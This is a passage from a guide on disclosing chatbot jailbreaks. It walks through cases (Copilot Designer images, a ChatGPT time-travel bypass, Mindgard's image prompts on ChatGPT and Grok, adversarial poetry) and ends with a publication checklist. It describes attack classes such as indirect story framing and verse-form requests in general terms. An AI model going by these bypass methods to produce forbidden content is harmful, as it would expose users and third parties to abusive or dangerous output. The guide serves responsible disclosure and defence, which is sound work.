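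Microsoft gave Jones a poor answer when it sent him to OpenAI. He pointed out that ChatGPT used the same model but didn't produce the same harmful images, because OpenAI had put different safeguards around the model. Microsoft therefore had a good deal to fix in its own product.

Jones's finding was also unusually well suited to an early warning, because people were getting these pictures from innocent requests and publicity would not have taught anyone a secret method. When Microsoft refused to withdraw the tool, Jones urged it to add disclosures for users, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. Disclosures would have been easy for Microsoft to add, and parents could have used the information straight away.

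As an employee, Jones could report internally but also had a job to lose. AIWI says he still works at Microsoft.

### Dave Kuszmar and CERT/CC

Dave Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, discovered a jailbreak of ChatGPT in November 2024. Neither OpenAI nor various US authorities listened to him, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. The technology news site BleepingComputer tried to reach OpenAI for him in December and got no response, so it referred him to CERT/CC, which did get through. (DigitPatrox reposted BleepingComputer's account.)

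*ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak that CERT/CC reproduced several times in a row. ChatGPT would delete the tester's request for violating its policies, then answer it anyway. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the finding 45 days later, on 30 January 2025.

The published note says that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. But SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* reports that BleepingComputer found the jailbreak still worked that morning. CERT/CC had followed its policy of publishing even when there is no fix, but the note also explained the method in general terms. In the harm model, publishing a method that still works raises the daily harm from 2 to 20.

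The case still supports using a coordinator, because CERT/CC got an answer from a company that had not replied to the finder or to a journalist. It also fits Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors respond faster to flaws that CERT/CC handles. They suggest this is because CERT/CC has better lines of communication with vendors and gives them useful analysis of the flaws.

Kuszmar was later among those who reported jailbreaks that worked on several companies' products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC considered these jailbreaks low in severity on their own but more dangerous because they worked on so many products. Various companies changed their services in response, and a single tester would have struggled to get that many to act.

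### Mindgard, OpenAI and SpaceXAI

Mindgard had published one ChatGPT image jailbreak in 2026 before it found the altered viral prompt. The first jailbreak produced sexualised images of invented and real people. Mindgard reported it on 28 January and published it 22 days later, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then adjusted the prompt and still got disturbing pictures, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

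Mindgard reported the altered viral prompt in May and received an automated reply. OpenAI's first attempt to block the prompt was easy to get round, according to BBC reporting summarised in Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised violent images*, and the company took further action only after the BBC's enquiry. By 18 June the story had spread to other countries, and InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) covered OpenAI's response. Mindgard also got past the new safeguards and concluded that OpenAI had probably added "a pretty simple classifier" without changing the model's underlying tendency.

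Somebody at OpenAI had apparently tried to block the prompt before a journalist called, so the private report had some effect, even though the automated reply made it look as though OpenAI had ignored it. The press enquiry led to a second attempt and a public statement, but the gap remained.

On 11 June, Mindgard found that the prompt also worked on Grok. The timeline in its *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* shows that Mindgard sent a report to SpaceXAI's safety address on 12 June, received an automated reply the same day, and published on 14 July. Waiting 32 days is reasonable when a company hasn't answered, but the timeline lists only one message from Mindgard, fewer than its own policy describes.

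The result was less clear than the headline suggested. Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it, and Mindgard replied that prohibited content can appear after several attempts. Reporting how often the prompt worked in a fixed number of new conversations would have explained the disagreement. SpaceXAI also warns in its terms that Grok may produce sexual or violent material in response to some requests, so part of what Mindgard found may not have broken Grok's rules.

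The order of events put Grok's users at some risk. The ChatGPT story was in the press six days after Mindgard's report to SpaceXAI, so anyone who pieced the prompt together from the coverage could have tried it on Grok. Mindgard helped by keeping quiet about Grok until July, but it says the prompt works on various other models. It would have been safer to test the main competitors first, tell all the affected companies on the same day and hold the press coverage until they had had time to respond.

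Mindgard also sells AI security testing, so worldwide coverage is good advertising for it. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but a finder who profits from publicity has a reason to publish early, while the company that makes the product has a reason to delay.

### Pliny the Liberator and Fable 5

Pliny announced on X that they had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 less than 48 hours after its release on 9 June 2026. The post described the kinds of techniques involved. According to Infobae, Pliny says the purpose is to show people the risks before criminals exploit them.

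Pliny publicly claimed to have beaten Fable's safeguards, but a screenshot of a forbidden answer can't show whether the answer would help a criminal. According to Anthropic, the government's order against Fable arose from a private report by Amazon. A private report can have very public consequences and draw a stronger reaction than a public boast.

Pliny also runs a Discord community of more than 20,000 members who develop jailbreaks together. If a finder shares a method with a group that large, the lower rate in the harm model doesn't apply, even if the post never leaves the server. OpenAI has worked with Pliny to strengthen its safeguards, even though Pliny publishes jailbreaks. An unknown user who posts a jailbreak is more likely to lose their account.

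### How to decide

These cases became public because something went wrong or somebody wanted attention, so they make private reporting look worse than it probably is. A report that a company answered and acted on within two weeks would not make the news. It therefore makes sense to report privately first in most cases and to decide in advance what would justify going further.

1. **Keep some methods private for good.** If the output could help someone build a weapon, or if the method strips the clothes from photographs of real people, no deadline makes the working prompt safe to publish. The tester can still set a date for saying that the gap exists. If apparent CSAM was involved, the tester should not publish anything about how it appeared.

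2. **Find out whether the method is already public.** If it is, the company should get the links with the report, and a week is long enough to wait before warning users. The tester should not repost the method, even to condemn it.

3. **Warn users early if they can come to harm by accident.** Copilot Designer's users could, and so could a lonely person whose companion app begins to encourage self-harm. A warning should tell people something they can act on, such as switching off a feature or not leaving a child alone with the app. If all they can do with it is go looking for the gap, it should wait. The company should normally have a day or two to respond first, but not if somebody may be in immediate danger.

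4. **Otherwise, set a deadline.** The default is 45 days, or longer if the company has confirmed the gap, explained the delay and kept sending updates. For a trivial gap at a company that answers its mail, there may be no need for a deadline at all.

5. **Go to a coordinator if several companies have the gap, or if one company won't answer about a serious one.** CERT/CC may decline even a valid report because the severity is low or it lacks the staff. A tester should tell the coordinator about any date already promised to the company.

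6. **Go to a regulator if people are still at risk and the company may be breaking the law.** There is no need to wait for the deadline. But the Federal Trade Commission acknowledged Jones's letter on the day it arrived, and no public result followed that anyone has traced to it, so a complaint is a poor way to get a fix this month.

7. **Go to a journalist if the company has ignored a well-documented report and the public would want to know.** A press office may answer when a safety address doesn't, though BleepingComputer's experience shows that it may not. Before handing over evidence, the tester should agree with the journalist on what will stay out of print. Malwarebytes, for example, covered Mindgard's finding but chose not to link to its post, partly because OpenAI had apparently not responded to the report. Anyone who has signed an NDA should read it again before this step and the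 two before it.

The captain's case is fairly easy. The plain request never made him swear in the tests, so a seven-year-old is unlikely to do so by accident, and the tester can wait before publishing. If the company hasn't answered by 28 November, the tester should write again, and on 29 December they can tell other parents that characters in the app sometimes swear, without giving the wording. If the plain request had also made him swear, the tester should have told parents in the first week.

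## How much detail to publish, and what disclaimers do

The tester's post about the captain could say only that he sometimes swears, or it could go as far as printing the request that made him swear. The table lists four levels of detail, each including the ones above it, and shows who gains what from each.

| Level of detail | Users | Other researchers | Developers | Abusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
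| Notice: a gap exists, with the product, date and rate | Enough to decide whether to use the product | A lead, but nothing they can check | Public pressure to fix it | Knowledge that it is worth looking |
| General class of weakness | Little more | A way to test whether other products share it | Competitors can check their own products | A direction to search in, and sometimes most of the method |
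| Redacted transcript | A sense of how bad the output is | Evidence that it broke the rule | Competitors see what the failure looks like | Clues, especially if the redaction is careless |
| Working input | Almost nothing they need | The means to repeat the test | Competitors can test it at once | A method to copy |

The product's developer gains little from the extra detail, because it should already have the full report. If it doesn't, the tester should send one before posting. Longpre and colleagues think many jailbreaks end up on social media partly because reporting channels are hard to find, and they call some of those posts irresponsible.

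Some people have published only working inputs. Fortune (2023) described an early website where visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote for those that worked best. The site was equally convenient for researchers and everyone else.

### The captain at each level

A notice about the captain could read:

> On 14 November 2026, a pirate captain I created in this app swore at a rival in 7 of 20 new conversations (95% interval: 18% to 57%) when I worded the request in one particular way. A plain request for an insult produced no swearing in 20 conversations. I used Android version 4.2, a free adult account and English.

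The words "in one particular way" matter. Without them, a parent would think that a third of all conversations with pirates end in swearing.

The version matters too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another trained separately on the same mix of data. The models tested were small, but the result is a good reason not to write "ChatGPT does this" after testing one version on one evening. The story app doesn't show which model it uses, so the tester can only give the app's version and the date.

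To describe the general class of weakness, the tester could add:

> The wording that worked asked for the insult indirectly, as part of the story. I tried eight wordings. I tested only one character.

Someone who runs another story app now knows what to test. A teenager who wants the captain to swear also knows roughly where to start, but still has to find wording that works.

A redacted transcript could add:

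> In the fourth conversation I sent one message [withheld]. The captain called his rival a coward, then used [a swear word from the list in my report]. The app showed the whole reply without a warning.

A report that hides both the request and the eighteenth-century oath tells readers that the output filter missed a word, but they can't judge whether that word counts as swearing. The tester might instead print the oath and hide only the request.

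Redaction can fail when the remaining text reveals the request. A character often repeats part of the user's message in its reply, and the character's name or greeting may reveal the rest. Testers can check for this by showing the redacted version to a friend and asking them to write down their guess at the request, without sending the guess to the app. If the guess is close, the tester should cut more.

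Readers can also find withheld details in public material. In *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, the BBC withheld Mindgard's prompt, which was an altered version of a joke prompt. But Android Authority had already described the joke prompt and named the X user who seems to have discovered it. The BBC was right to withhold the altered version, though the earlier article gave a determined reader a good starting point.

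Publishing the working input would let other people repeat the captain test and check the 35% figure. It would also let any child who saw the post make the captain swear in about a third of conversations. Swearing does so little harm that a tester could reasonably publish the input after a fix, but few readers would have any use for it.

### Adversarial poetry: what withholding the prompts achieved

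Sometimes naming the general class of weakness reveals nearly the whole method. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answered forbidden requests written as verse. Their 20 hand-written poems got harmful answers 62% of the time across 25 models from nine companies. They named the weakness in the paper's title but withheld the poems, printing a harmless verse about a baker instead.

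The researchers told WIRED that the poems were too dangerous to share (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025). They said they were being cautious because the method was "probably easier than one might think", but that ease also makes it doubtful how much withholding the poems achieved. According to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, anyone who can write a few stanzas can use the method.

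The paper's second experiment gives a rough idea of how much knowing the general class of attack would help an abuser. A language model rewrote 1,200 existing test requests as verse, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 43%. The two experiments used different requests, and the model had five of the withheld poems to imitate, so someone who knew only the paper's title would probably do worse, but they would still have a large part of the method.

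The effect varies by product. Writing prompts in verse raised the rate of unsafe responses from about 10% to 72% with DeepSeek's models, and from about 2% to 9% with OpenAI's. Naming this class of attack therefore endangered users of the least protected models most, and it also gave those models' developers the most to fix.

The researchers could hardly have warned other developers without naming the class of attack. The Guardian reported that they told every company before publishing and offered to share all their data, but had heard back only from Anthropic. Withholding the poems was still sensible, since some concerned weapons and a tested prompt saves an abuser time, but it protected people less than the phrase "too dangerous to share" suggests.

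*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) published the complete source code of a program that generates and tests jailbreaks, along with step-by-step instructions, but withheld its database of successful prompts. The paper described those prompts as highly effective and a severe risk in the wrong hands. Withholding them stops people who can only copy and paste, but anyone with the program and enough computing power can generate new ones.

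In return, any developer can run the program against a new safeguard without asking the team's permission, which is useful to specialists testing models. A community tester who publishes a script to make the captain swear would get no similar benefit, because the company can already run the request as often as it likes.

A published method may also work on products it wasn't designed for. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published a way to break the safeguards of open-source models. The New York Times (2023) reported that the researchers were surprised when it also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude.

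### The argument for releasing the prompts

The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision to withhold the poems, writing in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* that "They should release their data". He didn't argue the point at length, but the paper gives readers several reasons to want the data.

The researchers sent each poem to each model only once. GPT-5 gave a harmful answer to 2 of the 20. By the method used for the captain, that result is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 30%, and nobody can narrow the range without the poems. The paper is also inconsistent in places. The text gives Anthropic's models rates of 45–55% on the hand-written poems, but the table gives 10%, 35% and 45%. Several of the researchers work for DexAI, which the study helped to publicise.

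Independent testing has often shown that defences were weaker than they first seemed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers proposed many seemingly effective defences over the past decade, and that later evaluations found flaws in most of them. If an attack stays secret, outsiders can't check a company's claim to have fixed it.

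*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) partly supports the critics. The team reviewed the available documentation for each attack in the benchmark and tried different configurations, but couldn't always reproduce the published success rates. The team tested the attacks on models of its own choosing, so the original figures may still be correct. But without the documentation, nobody would have known how much the results depended on the conditions. However, the benchmark's own description leaves out operational details so that readers can't copy the attacks or train a model to pass the test.

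One answer to the critics is to share the prompts privately with people who can check them. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, withhold the prompts and outputs of a second jailbreak but invite researchers with a legitimate scientific interest to request access. They decide each request "solely at our discretion", which is a weakness because the finder can turn away the people most likely to find a mistake. It would be fairer if an independent person held the prompts.

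Sharing a prompt privately can let others check a jailbreak without making the prompt public. Mindgard showed Axios its prompt and a video of the jailbreak working. Because Axios had seen the prompt, it could report Grok's refusals, and readers learned that the jailbreak was less reliable than the video suggested.

Finders can also release part of the data. The team that compared identically trained models published its code, its models and a verdict for each prompt, but left out the models' responses and listed the prompts by number and source. Icaro Lab, where Bisconti and colleagues work, could do something similar by publishing a verdict for each poem and model. That would settle what the Claude figures were without printing any of the poems. Somebody would still have to read a sample of the answers to check whether the verdicts were right.

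A tester working alone can easily make a withheld input checkable later by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file that contains it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and altering the file changes the hash. If a dispute arises, the tester can show the file to an agreed third person, who recalculates the hash. The file should include some random characters, because otherwise people could guess a short prompt and test their guesses against the hash.

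### What the usual disclaimers do

The disclaimer "for educational purposes only" gives readers no information about the product or the test. It can't stop an abuser from copying a prompt in the post, cancel terms of use that the poster has accepted, or make illegal content legal. Where intent matters, it might be weak evidence of good faith, but reporting the problem to the company before posting would be much stronger evidence.

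A warning about disturbing content tells people what they are about to see, including the staff who have to read the report. They may need it, since the pictures from ChatGPT left one of Mindgard's own researchers in tears, according to Malwarebytes. But a warning doesn't make it lawful to publish an image, and there is little reason to think it keeps readers away.

Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2022) found 12 reports that met the criteria for *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. In the journal version (2023), they concluded that warnings had no effect on how people felt about the material or how much they learned from it, but reliably made people more anxious beforehand. Warnings either made no difference to whether people looked at the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to look. The researchers suggested that forbidden material may be more tempting,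 according to Medical Xpress (2023).

These findings don't apply directly to a post about a chatbot. *Trigger warnings do not work, according to recent meta-analysis* reports that the studies covered warnings about material that might bring back painful memories or emotions, and excluded general ratings such as PG-13. The studies didn't test disclaimers on jailbreak posts, so they can't show whether "for educational purposes only" changes what readers do with a prompt. Testing that would require showing people the same post with and without the disclaimer. For upsetting pictures, it is safer to describe them in words than to include them.

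Writing "reported to the developer" in a post helps other testers avoid sending the same report and lets users know that the company is aware of the gap. Including dates, as Mindgard (2026) did in the timeline for its Grok finding, makes the claim checkable, because the company can dispute any that are false. Reporting can also help a tester qualify for a safe harbour, but mentioning the report in the post adds no protection. The statement does little to prevent misuse, and an abuser may even learn from it that the gap is still open.

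The disclaimer "Fixed as of this date" helps users decide whether they still need to be careful, if the post explains who checked and how. A company's announcement and a tester's 20 failed attempts are different kinds of evidence, and neither rules out that a reworded request would still work, as Mindgard's first image jailbreak showed. The disclaimer may matter if the tester has agreed to publish only after a fix, but otherwise it doesn't give them permission to publish. Announcing a fix doesn't reduce misuse, though the fix itself may.

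A statement of what the test did not show is often the most useful of the five. Parents, journalists and other testers can use it to judge how far to rely on the result, and it could help the tester if the company complains that the post accuses it of too much. Bisconti and colleagues list seven limitations, including that they tested only single messages in English and Italian and did not test any extra filters companies put around their models. WIRED nevertheless opened its article by telling readers that they could get ChatGPT to help build a nuclear bomb by asking in a poem. It also said the method had worked on all 25 systems, although the smallest GPT-5 model refused all 20 hand-written poems. Readers can easily miss a limitation near the end of a paper, so the main one belongs next to the headline figure.

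A statement about the limits of testing needs some care, because a list of untested possibilities can give abusers ideas. "We tested one character" is enough, without adding "We haven't checked whether this also removes clothing from photographs," which invites people to try it.

The table shows how to replace the usual wording in the captain's case with facts that somebody could check.

| Usual wording | Version that somebody could check |
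|---|---|
| For educational purposes only | Leave it out, and write "I have withheld the request" if that is true |
| Warning: disturbing content | Contains one swear word |
| Reported to the developer | Sent to the company's safety address on 14 November, with a reminder on 28 November. No answer by 29 December |
| Fixed | The company announced a fix on this date. The original request then failed in 20 of 20 new conversations. I tried no other wordings |
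| Results may vary | One private character, one account, one evening |

### Other people's characters, chats and pictures

A link to a public character that breaks the rules is a working input, because readers only have to open it and start talking. The tester should send the link to the company but leave it out of the post, along with the character's exact name if readers could use it to find the character.

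The post usually shouldn't name the character's maker either. They may be a teenager, and the fault may lie with the platform. If the same wording makes every pirate character swear, naming the person who built one of them sends angry strangers to someone who did nothing unusual. If the maker set out to break the rules, the user can report them to the company, or to the police if the character targets a real person.

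Private conversations often contain more personal details than the tester notices. A chat with a companion app may mention a former partner, an illness or a workplace, and cropping the screenshot won't remove those details if they are in the message that shows the safety gap. It is better to copy out the few sentences needed and change any details about people. Publishing somebody else's conversation requires their permission. A parent who finds sexual messages on a teenager's phone has good reason to report them, but the teenager may be hurt again if classmates recognise the story online.

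A tester should never repost a sexual or degrading image of a real person, even blurred, because the clothes or the room may still identify the person to people who know them. The post can describe what the product did without describing the person.

It is fair to credit the community that found the gap, but its discussion often contains the prompt. A post can instead name the forum or the finder, with their agreement, without linking to the thread. Some finders won't agree. According to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, people hoard some jailbreaks so that companies don't close them. Their wish to keep a gap open doesn't justify leaving it unreported, but a tester can leave out their names if they prefer.

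A forum's rules may prohibit posts that the law allows. On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users according to PiunikaWeb (2025). WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reported that Reddit cited its rule against breaking the site. A user there had posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and somebody had replied with a fake image. The Star (2025) reported that Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED alerted it.

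The ban shows that useful discussion can disappear along with the abusive posts around it, so testers should keep their own copy of anything they may need as evidence. Reddit doesn't necessarily forbid every post about a jailbreak. Its spokesperson pointed to the rule against intimate images made without consent, which wouldn't cover a parent's warning about a swearing pirate. PiunikaWeb reported that X was changing its rules at the same time to make jailbreaking punishable. Anyone who plans to post should read the forum's current rules first, and ask a moderator if they are unclear.

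### Checklist for a public post

1. The company has the full report, and the deadline has passed or the tester has a good reason to publish earlier.
2. The post names the product, version, type of account, language and date of the test.
3. It gives the number of successes and attempts, and the result of the plain request.
4. It explains what users can do, such as changing a setting or supervising a child.
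5. It gives no more detail than those readers need. If it describes the general class of weakness, the tester has considered whether that is enough to repeat the method.
6. A friend has read the redacted version and couldn't guess the request.
7. No link, character name, screenshot or file leads to the working input.
8. Nobody can identify a character's maker, a private user or a person in a picture, unless that person has agreed.
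9. Dates show when the tester reported the gap, what the company answered and who checked any fix.
10. The main limitation stands beside the main result, and the post doesn't suggest other things to try.
11. The people who found the gap have credit if they want it.
12. The post follows the forum's rules and any NDA the tester has signed.
13. The tester has a way to receive corrections, and will update the post if the company fixes the gap or somebody finds a mistake.
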